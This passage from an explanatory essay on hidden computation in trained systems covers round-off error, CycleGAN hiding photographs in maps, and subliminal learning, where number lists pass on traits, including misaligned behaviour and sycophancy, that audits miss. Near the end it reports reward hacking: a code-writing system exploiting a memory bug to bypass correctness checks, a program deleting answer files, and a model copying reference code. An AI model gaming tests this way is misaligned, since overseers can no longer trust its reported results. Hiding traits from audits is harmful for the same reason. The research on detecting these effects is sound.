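Comparisons between conditions were more reliable, because the round-off was similar in each. As a simplified example, suppose the true values in two conditions are 0.001 and 0.003, and rounding adds 0.009 to both. The measurements, 0.010 and 0.012, are far too large and their ratio is wrong, but their difference of 0.002 is correct. The difference is correct only if rounding adds the same error to both conditions.

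Zhu used several checks to catch such errors. Four runs of an identical model had to agree bit for bit, to rule out variation between runs as the cause of any difference between the four merged and unmerged models. Zhu also calculated how much the result could change if the stored values shifted by up to half a rounding step, and did not count any measurement below this noise floor. These checks had already shown that one bfloat16 estimate was pure noise. The same precautions make sense for ablation and patching, because their results are also differences between two runs, and a small effect may be no larger than the rounding error.

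### What replacement networks leave out

Replacement networks introduce another kind of error, which analysts usually measure only on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead calculated a worst-case limit for small changes to a sentence, such as replacing words with synonyms. For a transcoder, they looked for the smallest δ such that

| layer's output − transcoder's output | ≤ δ

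for every number in the output and every internal state in a chosen region around the original one. For a sparse autoencoder, the comparison is between its input and its reconstruction of that input.

The method resembles the interval analysis used to prove image classifiers robust. A verifier calculates an upper limit on the difference, and a search for bad cases provides a lower limit. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the difference was substantial in every layer and grew in later layers. Both limits rose, so the growth was not just a result of the verifier overestimating the difference. For the first layer's autoencoder, the certified upper limit was below 1, but small changes in wording shifted the model's own internal values by similar amounts.

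Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 to keep the worst-case difference small. This cut the certified limit by about 90 per cent and reduced the number of active patterns to an average of 13.9. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest patterns were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when the wording changed. This may be partly due to the model itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21 per cent of cases.

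A replacement network could miss an unusual computation, because a short list of patterns may leave out anything rare, spread thinly over many neurons or hard to express as patterns. A calculation based on rounding might be all three. It could produce small, irregular jumps that add little to the average error but matter if a later layer amplifies them or two tokens are nearly tied. The certified limit might not cover these jumps, because it applies to the networks' equations.

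But a large remainder is not evidence of such a computation, because it may consist of ordinary features that the replacement had no room for, or of slightly wrong amounts of the features it does include. Retraining the autoencoder reduced the certified gap in layer 6 without changing GPT-2, so most of that gap came from how the autoencoder had been trained. Ladner and Althoff point out that even a replacement that matches the model closely, and so leaves a small remainder, can lack a feature that matters for safety.

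Ablating the remainder, which is the difference between a layer's output and its replacement's, could be more informative than measuring its size. An analyst could record the remainder, remove it from the model's internal state, and test an ability in both bfloat16 and single precision. If the ability survived in single precision but failed in bfloat16, the remainder might contain something that depends on rounding. If it failed equally in both, the replacement would probably be missing part of the computation that the model's equations describe.

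## Information in data that people cannot read

Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a network can respond to a change of one or two steps that no viewer would notice. Text and lists of numbers can also carry hidden information through slight shifts in how often one item follows another. In these cases the quirk is in how the data is encoded, and the arithmetic may be ordinary.

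### Photographs stored in maps

An early example came from CycleGAN, a method for converting one kind of image into another without matched pairs to learn from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. A network F turns photographs into maps, and a network G turns maps into photographs. Two more networks judge whether the results look real. The training rule also requires a round trip to return the original image, by penalizing

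|G(F(x)) − x| + |F(G(y)) − y|

where x is a photograph and y is a map.

Training was meant to force F to draw what was in the photograph. But photographs that differ only in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree can fit the same map, so G could not restore these details from an ordinary map. Yet G reproduced the original photographs almost exactly, including ones that neither network had seen in training. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey on F's map, but the dots reappeared in G's photograph.

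When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the generated maps, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked blank. A real map treated the same way had no such pattern. They then added random noise to the maps and measured how much G's photographs changed. Noise of about three brightness steps changed them nearly as much as any larger amount did. Noise that varied gradually across the image had little effect. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. This was in effect a transfer test, because the map looked the same but its encoding had changed.

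In another test, Chu and colleagues edited a photograph by pasting a tree onto a field in two different places, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. The changes extended far beyond the trees, but G could still draw a tree when they masked the distant pixels. Adding one of the changes to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree, so the pattern was not a fixed symbol for "tree".

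The experimenters could make G produce any photograph they chose by making a faint change to almost any map. The change needed became smaller as training went on, so G grew more sensitive to the signal while F learned to encode it.

The analysts knew why the signal arose, how faint it was and that small changes roughly added up, but they did not find a code that would let a person read the dots on the roof from the map without running G. The step called "drawing a map" was misnamed, because it also stored the photograph. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra image channel for the missing details, which would at least put the information where an analyst would look.

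### Number lists that pass on a preference

CycleGAN's two networks trained together under a rule that rewarded hiding information. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that language models could pass on information without that reward. They called this *subliminal learning* and published a later version of their paper in Nature in 2026.

The experimenters start with two copies of a model. They give one copy, the teacher, a trait, often through a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) telling it to love a certain animal. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. The other copy, the student, trains on what remains without seeing the system prompt. The experimenters then ask the student to name its favourite animal.

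*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives an example from a teacher model prompted to love owls. The model was given the numbers 817, 53, 29, 751 and 372 and added 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857, and neither list has any apparent connection to owls.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and a teacher that preferred cats. They collected 2,000 answers from each model.

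| Model | Answers naming the cat |
|---|---|
| Original model | 3.1% |
| Student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher | 2.9% |
| Student trained on numbers from the cat-loving teacher | 91.1% |

The control with the unbiased teacher shows that training on lists of numbers does not by itself give this model a preference for cats. In a separate comparison, the result varied with the material, at 90.8 per cent for random numbers, 63.1 per cent for gibberish and 34.3 per cent for answers to medical questions.

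The trait need not be harmless. Experimenters have also transmitted attitudes to political figures and misaligned behaviour, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026). The Nature researchers considered the traits they chose, such as favourite animals and trees, simplistic, according to a press summary from Nature Asia.

Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the data, but a language model acting as judge could not detect it, according to Hadley and Gultepe. A model also could not identify the trait after reading hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, much as JPEG compression destroyed CycleGAN's photographs, so the signal cannot consist only of a few numbers that appear more often.

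The student's new preference can also be hard to notice if an evaluator leaves out the system prompt used in training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used Qwen's standard system prompt when training a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student named the wolf in up to 50.4 per cent of answers with that prompt, but in only about 13 per cent without it, not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent.

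Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to a single word. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additions to a model's weights without changing the weights themselves. For the cat and eagle students, keeping the additions only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the effect, and dropping them only at that word removed it. This ablation located where the student's behaviour began, but the teacher's numbers were still unreadable.

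They also concluded that the phenomenon was an artifact of LoRA, because the effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of LoRA addition and vanished when they trained all the model's weights. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) disagree. They biased the teacher with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to its internal state, and the trait transferred even when they trained every weight. They also cite a later experiment by Lawrence Feng, in which transfer occurred at every size of LoRA addition once the learning rate and amount of data suited it. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't seem to require LoRA, though the evidence that ordinary prompted traits are fragile still stands.

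### Handwritten digits and one small step

A much smaller experiment shows how such transfer is possible. Cloud and colleagues gave a digit classifier some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher model to classify MNIST digits using only its ten ordinary outputs. They then trained a student model, which started from the same random weights, to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of noise. The student could then classify digits, even though its training included no digit images or labels.

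In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment 100 times with three extra outputs. The students averaged 55.28 per cent accuracy on real digits, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent. Li and colleagues used a slightly different network to test what the effect required.

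| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |
| Same start, training only the layer for the extra outputs | 8.37% |
| Same start, training only the earlier layers | 73.11% |

The ordinary and extra outputs share the earlier layers, so training one kind of output can change the other. Both students had the same design and copied the same outputs but, more surprisingly, only the one that started from the same weights as the teacher learned to classify.

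Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this for one small training step. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ₀. The teacher takes a small step that reduces its error L on some task:

Δ = −η ∇L(θ₀)

The student then tries to match the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. Let J be the table of slopes that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimizes the squared difference, its first step is

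student's step = α JᵀJΔ

where α is a positive step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying this step by the slope of L gives the approximate change in the student's error on the teacher's task:

change in L ≈ −(α/η) |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student's error falls or, to this approximation, stays the same. It stays the same only if the teacher's step left the outputs on those inputs unchanged. The result does not depend on what the inputs mean, so they can be noise.

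This can happen in a model with only two weights, p and q, whose first output is p + q and second output is p − 2q. The teacher and student are copies of this model, and both start with p and q at 0. Training raises the teacher's first output by adding 0.1 to each weight, which also moves its second output to −0.1. The student is then trained to match only that second output. To lower the student's second output, gradient descent reduces p and raises q by twice as much, perhaps to −0.01 and 0.02. The student's second output falls to −0.05, and its first rises to 0.01, although it was never trained on the teacher's first output.

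If the student instead starts with q at 0.2, its second output is −0.4, which must rise to match the teacher's. The same kind of step raises p to 0.01 and lowers q to 0.18. The first output then falls from 0.2 to 0.19, which moves the student away from the teacher's goal even though the target is the same as before.

The theorem does not guarantee that the effect will be large, or that it will continue over thousands of steps as the slopes change, so Kitkana and Arora measured it throughout training. The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78 per cent of steps. The alignment had an average cosine of only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

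They then removed from each update the part that helped with digits. The students copied the extra outputs as well as before, but their average accuracy on digits fell to 10.14 per cent. This is strong evidence that the small alignment caused the learning. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) found that the amount of transfer in a similar network could be predicted. The closer the direction of the student's first update was to the overall change in the teacher's weights, the more accurate the student later became, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

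The theorem fits language models less closely, because their students usually see a filtered sample of the teacher's text instead of its exact outputs. Most demonstrations need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), which treats learning from a steered teacher as a noisy inverse problem. The student has to work back from random samples to the vector that steered the teacher, and errors that are barely visible in a single update can dominate the final result. Correcting for how strongly the model's outputs respond to different directions substantially improved the student's direction.

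### A signal tied to its starting model

Language models also transmit traits most reliably when the student and teacher come from the same original model. A teacher's number list therefore resembles a circuit configuration tied to one chip, because its effect depends on the student's starting weights. Changing those weights is like moving the circuit to another chip.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether accidental details of the weights carry the signal. They added random noise to every weight table they could without making the model incoherent, then used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Meta's Llama. Noise should have weakened the signal if it relied on meaningful associations, such as nines for a cat's nine lives.

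Hadley and Gultepe suggest that the teacher acts rather like a random network, turning each trait into an arbitrary shift in the numbers, and that a student with the same accidental properties can learn the trait from those shifts. These properties could come from random starting weights, overlapping features or floating-point error, but the experiment did not separate them. It also did not give the teacher and student different noise, which would have tested more directly whether they need to share these properties. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that sensitivity to added noise does not prove that noise carries the signal in an unaltered model.

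This case differs from Thompson's chip in several ways. Thompson could not make a second copy of his chip, but anyone with the starting weights can copy them exactly and repeat the training. The training involves no unmeasured physical quantity. An analyst can calculate how training on any list of numbers would change any weight, which is how Kitkana and Arora found the part of the update responsible.

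The tone circuit depended on the chip's properties whenever it ran, whereas a student depends on its starting weights only while it learns the trait. Afterwards the preference is part of the student's own weights, and the student could be moved to another computer like any other model.

Different language models have more in common than two sets of random weights do. Hu and colleagues report that transfer between models is possible when the teacher's answers cover a broad range of subjects. Another method uses existing pairs of answers instead of a teacher's writing. A small model, OLMo-2-1B, scores each pair by how much a hidden prompt, such as one demanding flattery, would change its preference between the two answers. The highest-scoring pairs look unrelated to the prompt, but training on 25,000 of them increased the prompted trait in OLMo-2-1B and in four unrelated models.

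### Structure that people happen not to see

These exceptions support another reading, that the signals are real regularities people do not perceive. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued this about adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that fool classifiers. They attributed these examples to patterns in ordinary data that are highly predictive but brittle, and that people cannot understand.

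Morgulis and Hewitt call one of that paper's experiments the clearest precursor of subliminal learning. The experiment trained a student on images containing a teacher's adversarial changes, with labels that matched the changes but would look wrong to a person. The student still became accurate on normal images, so the changes must have contained real information about the classes.

The philosophical reply *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that such features are useful for prediction, and suggests that people may miss them because their eyesight is limited or because they cannot grasp patterns spread across an image. It notes that these features would explain why an adversarial image often fools models with different designs and training data, since those models could all have learned the same features. It also describes an experiment in which people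 guessed a computer's label at well above chance for most adversarial images, so at least some of these signals may be partly visible to people.

The cause of adversarial examples is still in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere. On that account, adversarial examples would result from how the network stores features rather than from the images themselves.

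In subliminal learning, a teacher model that prefers cats writes slightly different numbers from an unbiased one, since otherwise training on them would have no effect. This shows the signal is statistically real, but it matters more whether the link between cats and those numbers exists outside the model that wrote them. Only closely related models should be able to learn the link if it is an accident of one set of weights, but if it exists more widely, unrelated models should be able to learn it too, as they learn Ilyas's features.

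On this test, the digit experiment clearly depended on an accident of the weights, because students with different starting weights stayed at chance. CycleGAN's signal carried real information about a photograph, in a code that the networks F and G had developed together. Most number lists seem more like these cases than like Ilyas's images, but Madl found a trait that was not tied to a starting model. The student learned from a teacher that favoured a particular company or brand, with that name removed from the training targets. The student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original value.

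Madl traced this to the table of weights that turns a model's final internal state into scores for tokens. Related words have similar rows in the table, so raising the scores of words related to a name also raises the name's score. Changing the name's row so that it no longer overlapped with the rows of those words nearly eliminated the effect, while random changes of the same size did not. Different models learn similar relations between words, which explains why the models did not need to start from the same weights. The hidden signal here is a regularity of language that a person could at least partly recognize.

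An earlier proposal similarly explained number lists by suggesting that an animal and a number such as 087 become "entangled" because their rows in the output table overlap. Hadley and Gultepe cite later experiments in which traits transferred without such overlap. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) adds that a "link" between an animal and a number can mean four things: the two may vary together in the model's answers, their rows may be similar, the animal may be readable from an internal state, or that state may control the answer. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

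The way a model encodes numbers can also distort the measurement. Some models store a three-digit number as one token and others as several. In two Qwen models, the apparent link seemed to reverse direction when the analysis pooled numbers of different lengths, but not when it compared only numbers of the same length.

### Reading the trait from inside a model

Reading the numbers had failed, so several groups looked inside the models. Hadley and Gultepe fed 512 examples of a steered teacher's numbers to the original, untrained model and compared its average internal state with its state on ordinary numbers. They found no trace of the animal the teacher had been steered toward. Tools that read internal states, including replacement networks, may therefore detect little at this stage.

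The gradients, which show how training on the numbers would change the internal state, did better. In Gemma they pointed partly along the teacher's steering vector, and adding them to the model shifted its preferences towards the right animal. The effect was weaker in Llama and absent when the teacher's trait came from a prompt. Hadley and Gultepe doubted that they would have recognized the signal, even in Gemma, without already having the correct vectors to compare it with.

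Morgulis and Hewitt froze the student and, without using the vector that had steered the teacher, trained a single vector to make the teacher's numbers more likely. The result was close to the original steering vector. They then added it to the student at increasing strengths, asked neutral questions such as "Who are you?", and gave the answers to another model to interpret. This procedure recovered animals and whole statements, such as "AI is superior to humans". It did not work in preliminary tests on teachers that had been prompted rather than steered. The search was also sensitive to the number format. It converged reliably in half precision with mixed-precision training, but failed or stalled without mixed-precision training.

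The trained students also differ depending on whether their teachers were steered or prompted. Students of steered teachers largely reproduced the steering vector, at the layer where the experimenters had applied it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students always learn this vector, whether or not they show the trait, and argues that prompted teachers work in the same way, with the prompt acting like a single vector. This is hard to reconcile with Hadley and Gultepe's results, in which students of prompted teachers acquired the trait without resembling the vector, and a single vector trained on the same data did not transmit it. The two groups used different models and different methods of finding the vector, so the disagreement may be about how often a single vector explains the transmission.

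After a student has been trained, an analyst can compare it with the original model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. For a Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher, the difference in internal state translated into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent that was given these clues and could question both models identified the preference and received the top grade. The study included only this one subliminal student, and Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students mostly gave uninterpretable tokens in a similar test, so the method may not work in general.

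The best results for prompted teachers came from Hu and colleagues, who searched for the teacher's prompt directly. Their reasoning starts from the usual measure of how badly a model predicts a set of answers. With a candidate prompt s in place of the true prompt s*, the average loss is

loss(s) = H + KL(s*, s)

H is the unavoidable randomness of the teacher's answers, and KL measures how much the two prompts' predictions differ. KL is never negative and is zero for the true prompt, so with unlimited, unfiltered data, no other prompt fits better than the true one, and under mild conditions none fits equally well.

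The difficulty is finding it among all possible texts. Their method, SALVE, works as follows:

1. It trains a *soft prompt*, a set of 128 internal token states that need not correspond to any real words, to make the numbers more likely.
2. It asks the same model to state its system prompt in words.
3. It builds up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the numbers.

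In 20 runs on data from teacher models that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the recovered prompts named the right animal. One began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". An existing method that also puts a soft prompt into words named the right animal in 17 runs. Seven other search methods never named it. Some of them found gibberish that predicted the numbers nearly as well, so a prompt can fit the data even when a person can learn nothing from reading it.

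SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had almost no effect on a student. Two Llama models, for example, barely changed their preferences under standard training. But they began to acquire the traits when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to their system prompt, or trained only the table that converts tokens into internal states. The data had therefore contained the signal, so a student that shows no trait is poor evidence that its training data are clean.

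The recovered prompts are not always trustworthy. One from a dataset chosen to encourage flattery included a warning about being judgmental about carbs. Hu and colleagues studied only data built to carry a hidden trait, and note that a single prompt may capture only the most prominent effect. SALVE identifies what the numbers transmit but not how they transmit it. The only known way to tell which continuation of a list is more typical of a cat-lover is to run the model. Hadley and Gultepe warn that if the structures responsible are noise, they may have no compact explanation.

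A trait that appears only under certain conditions may be even harder to find. Madl trained student models on data from a teacher model that agreed with users' false statements, and removed the words that expressed agreement or correction from the training targets. The students still acquired about 63 per cent of the teacher's tendency. It came from changes throughout the network, and there was no particular token to look for. None of the four audits that Madl tried in two families of models detected it.

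## Evolved programs taken apart

The number lists that pass on a preference for cats act through billions of weights, but some evolved programs are short enough for a person to read every instruction and carry it out by hand. Rounding and hidden voltages play no part in what these programs do. In the 1990s, a group at the Santa Fe Institute evolved programs of 128 bits but needed a new vocabulary to explain how the best ones worked.

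### A vote among cells that see only their neighbours

Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das describe these programs in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update at once by the same rule. They used 149 cells joined in a ring. Each cell's next value depended on its own value and those of the three neighbours on each side. Seven cells can hold 128 different patterns, so the rule is a table with 128 entries, each giving the middle cell's next value.

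The automaton had 298 steps to set every cell to 1 if more than half had started as 1, and to 0 otherwise. It could not count the 1s as an ordinary program would, because each cell can read only seven cells, including itself, and there is nowhere to keep a total. The obvious rule, in which each cell copies the majority of its seven, scored zero because it forms solid blocks of 0s and 1s that then stay in place. Mathematicians have proved that no rule of this type can succeed on rings of every length.

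In each generation, the genetic algorithm scored 100 tables on 100 new starting rows, kept the best 20 and replaced the other 80 with offspring of those 20, flipping about two bits in each. A table earned credit only for rows that ended entirely correct. After 100 generations, each of the 300 runs had settled on one of three strategies. The accuracies below are for one example of each strategy on random starting rows, which are hard because they contain nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

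| Strategy | Runs | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the same answer | 11 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Expand a block | 280 | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Particles | 9 | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The block-expanding rule turns every cell to 1 unless the row contains a block of at least eight 0s, which it spreads around the ring. In a row of 149 cells, such a block is a useful clue that 0s are in the majority. A longer row is likely to contain one even when 1s are in the majority, so the block is no longer a useful clue. The strategy relied on a coincidence of the row length used in the search, as tests on longer rows showed. The particle rule kept most of its accuracy on longer rows, so it must have been combining information from distant parts of the row.

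That entire rule, in hexadecimal, is 0504058605000F77037755877BFFB77F. Anyone can decode it and find, for example, that the middle cell of 0101010 becomes 0. But no single entry relates to majorities, because the behaviour comes from many entries acting together over many steps. Crutchfield and colleagues compare reading the table to explaining how a calculator finds square roots from the equations of motion of its electrons. A complete record of the cells' values would be no more helpful. These programs have no unmeasured variables or misnamed operations, but the table describes them at too low a level to explain their behaviour.

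### Boundaries that do the counting

The group printed each row beneath the last, with 1s in black and 0s in white. Under the best rule, the picture soon settles into three textures: solid black, solid white and a checkerboard. The group then built a filter that recognizes these textures in each row and blanks them out, leaving only the boundaries between them. These boundaries travel at fixed speeds and collide with predictable results, so the group called them particles.

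| Boundary, left to right | Movement per step |
|---|---|
| Black to white | none |
| White to checkerboard | 1 cell left |
| Checkerboard to black | 1 cell right |
| Checkerboard to white | 3 cells left |
| Black to checkerboard | 3 cells right |

The table omits the boundary from white to black because it immediately splits into two boundaries with a checkerboard growing between them. Half the cells in a checkerboard are black, so it marks a region that the rule has not yet assigned to white or black.

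Suppose the ring has settled into one white region of 60 cells and one black region of 89. The speeds in the table determine what happens next:

1. A checkerboard opens where white meets black on its right, and spreads one cell per step into each region. The other boundary, from black to white, stays still.
2. After 60 steps the checkerboard has consumed the white region and reaches the stationary boundary. It is now 120 cells long, and 29 black cells remain.
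3. The collision produces a boundary from black to checkerboard, which moves right at three cells per step. The far edge of the checkerboard moves the same way at only one cell per step, so the checkerboard shrinks by two cells per step.
4. After 60 more steps it is gone, and the whole ring is black.

The rule has identified the larger region by a race, without counting cells. When there are more regions, the result of one race feeds into the next. For example, 20 white cells followed by 30 black ones might lie between a large black region on the left and a large white region on the right. The collisions leave a new stationary boundary, and the 50 cells become 40 black and 10 white. Black's local lead has grown from 10 cells to 30, and this larger lead then affects races over longer distances.

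The particles also explain mistakes. Another evolved rule uses stripes instead of a checkerboard, and its boundaries close in on white regions half as fast as on black ones. One ring settled into 85 black cells and 64 white ones, but the black region disappeared first and the whole ring turned white. This rule's accuracy is 76.6 per cent on 149 cells, close to that of the best rule, but falls to 64.1 per cent on 999 cells.

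Even the best rule can go wrong in the opening steps, before the textures have formed. One row that began 48 per cent black had 65 cells in black regions and 44 in white ones after eight steps. The race that followed worked properly, but it picked black because black regions now covered more cells. In other rows, small regions of the majority colour are cut off inside larger regions of the minority colour. This becomes more common as the ring gets longer.

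### How well the particles predict the results

*Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata* (Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell, 1998) tests the account with a model that has particles but no cell-by-cell rule. The model starts once the textures have formed, about 12 steps in for the best rule, and places particles at random according to frequencies measured in 10,000 runs of the real automaton. It then moves them at their known speeds and replaces each colliding pair with its known product. The table compares the model with five successive rules from one evolutionary run.

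| Rule | Measured accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 52.9% |
| 3 | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 69.2% | 74.5% |
| 5 (best) | 77.0% | 76.9% |

The largest error arises because the fourth rule produces an additional long-lived texture that is missing from the list of particles and textures. The model therefore covers only the final stage of the calculation, which the rule usually gets right.

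Hordijk and colleagues also modelled automata that had to make all their cells flash in unison. The best automaton succeeded in every test, but the model predicted a success rate of 96.0 per cent. One of the automaton's textures repeats every four cells, so it cannot fill a ring of 149 cells, which is not a multiple of four. The model does not include this spacing, so in the model the texture sometimes fills the ring, which counts as a failure.

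These are good predictions from a short description, but the model leaves out the opening steps, when a random row turns into regions, and takes their outcome from measurements. The predictions also match only the overall success rate. The model and the automaton could both be right 77 per cent of the time but on different rows, so a stricter test would start both from the same particles and compare their answers row by row.

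Ablation gives more direct evidence that the particles matter. The checkerboard can persist only because of two entries in the table, so Crutchfield and colleagues flipped them in ancestors of the best rule. An ancestor from generation 8 already made checkerboards, but flipping the entries did not change its score. In generation 17, the same flip cut accuracy from 59.5 to 54 per cent. The checkerboard therefore began as a useless by-product and later acquired a function. In generation 18, the boundary from black to white stopped drifting, which made the race fair and raised accuracy to 69.1 per cent.

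*Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) describes this work as one of the few cases where people can understand such a computation in a spatially extended complex system. The analysts had some luck in that most of the textures were visible to the eye. The best rule also behaves much like one designed earlier for a different purpose, just as Miller's evolved adders used a principle engineers already knew. A later search found a rule with 86.3 per cent accuracy on 149 cells, but its textures are more complex.

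### A solution with too few rules

An analyst can misread a program even when its instructions are in familiar terms. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from Babak Hodjat, who was testing a system called EC-Star. EC-Star evolved sets of logical rules for a multiplexer, which uses some of its inputs to select which other input to pass on. Some of the solutions seemed to the experimenters to have too few rules to do this correctly.

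The researchers suspected a bug in the scoring, so they tested a solution on every possible input, and it was right every time. They learned why only by reading the code carefully and finding that the solution relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules.

A multiplexer with inputs a and b and a selector s shows how order can replace a condition. Suppose the engine works down a list and stops at the first rule that applies:

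1. If s is 1, output b.
2. Output a.

On its own, the second rule is wrong whenever s is 1 and the inputs differ. The engine reaches it only when s is 0, so in practice it means "otherwise, output a". Reversing the order of the rules would break the program, even if the rules themselves stayed the same.

Lehman and colleagues liken this to Thompson's tone circuit, since in both cases part of the solution lay outside what the analysts were examining. But the evaluation order was in the engine's code, whereas nobody has identified the physical effect that timed Thompson's tones. Testing every input showed that the small solution worked, and reading it together with the engine's code explained how. The anecdote includes no rule counts and no test with the rules reordered, so it is a clear illustration but weak evidence.

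The same collection includes programs that scored well by exploiting flaws in the test. One automatic repair system, meant to fix a faulty sorting program, made it return an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted. In another experiment, one candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which it and its competitors all received perfect scores.

### Fast GPU code that did not do the work

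In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that applied evolutionary search to programs written by language models. It translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, and then searched for faster versions. Sakana AI reported improvements on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and some of at least 50 times.

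Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the gains. *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page on Scrapbox, reproduces a statement in which Sakana AI thanked a reader for discovering that the system had cheated. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) also reports the company's admission that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which allowed it to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

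Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes an exploit of this type. A test may calculate the right answer with PyTorch, release the memory that held it, and then run the new kernel. If the kernel receives the same memory for its output, it can do nothing and still pass with a very fast time, because the memory still holds the right answer.

Someone who read only that kernel would expect it to fail, because it never writes a result. It succeeds because of how the test handles memory. The lab also found programs that contain a genuine CUDA kernel but never call it, and get their answers from a simpler or ready-made routine. A reader could explain one of those kernels perfectly and still be wrong about where the program's result came from.

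Later work made the tests harder to exploit. Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), documents kernels that passed the original KernelBench checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. It introduces a stricter test program that can also check the backward calculations used in training. In *Kevin* (2025), a model trained to write kernels sometimes copied the reference program, so the experimenters added strict rules against copying. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* evaluates optimized code on tasks the agents could not use during the search.

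Kernels labelled "correct" in older collections still need checking. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels for a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, it selected the fastest kernel marked correct that, on review, neither gamed the test nor merely called PyTorch.

Running a kernel on different system software can reveal a dependence that a single test misses. Wafer, a company that works on AI-written GPU code, had a faulty kernel that passed on version 6.4 of ROCm, the software that runs programs on AMD's graphics processors. The kernel used more of the chip's fast shared memory than allowed and read whatever was beyond the end. Version 7 does not launch such a kernel. Wafer also added a check that repeated runs give identical bits, because the stray contents change between runs.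 This check could also reject a sound kernel that adds numbers in a varying order.

### Changes that worked on other designs

A program optimized for one narrow purpose can still be useful for others. In *VPR-Evolve*, Wu, Jafri and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite VPR, an open-source program that computes where to put the parts of a design on a field-programmable gate array and how to wire them together. They evolved a separate version for each of five designs. The score weighted the delay of the design's slowest path at 0.5, wire length at 0.2 and VPR's own running time at 0.3. Ordinary VPR scored 1,000, and each point below that meant a weighted improvement of 1 per cent.

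They then applied each version, unchanged, to the other four designs. Seventeen of the 19 transfers that completed beat ordinary VPR, with scores from 987 to 997. The other two scored 1,003 and 1,011. On three designs, a version evolved for a different design did at least as well as the design's own version.

Some of the changes are also easy to read. When VPR groups parts, it uses a stepped formula to reduce the influence of distant ones. One change replaced this formula with a smooth bell-shaped curve. It added six lines, removed six, and cut the delay of a design called mcml from 47.91 to 46.65 nanoseconds. Other versions are longer, with up to 640 added lines.

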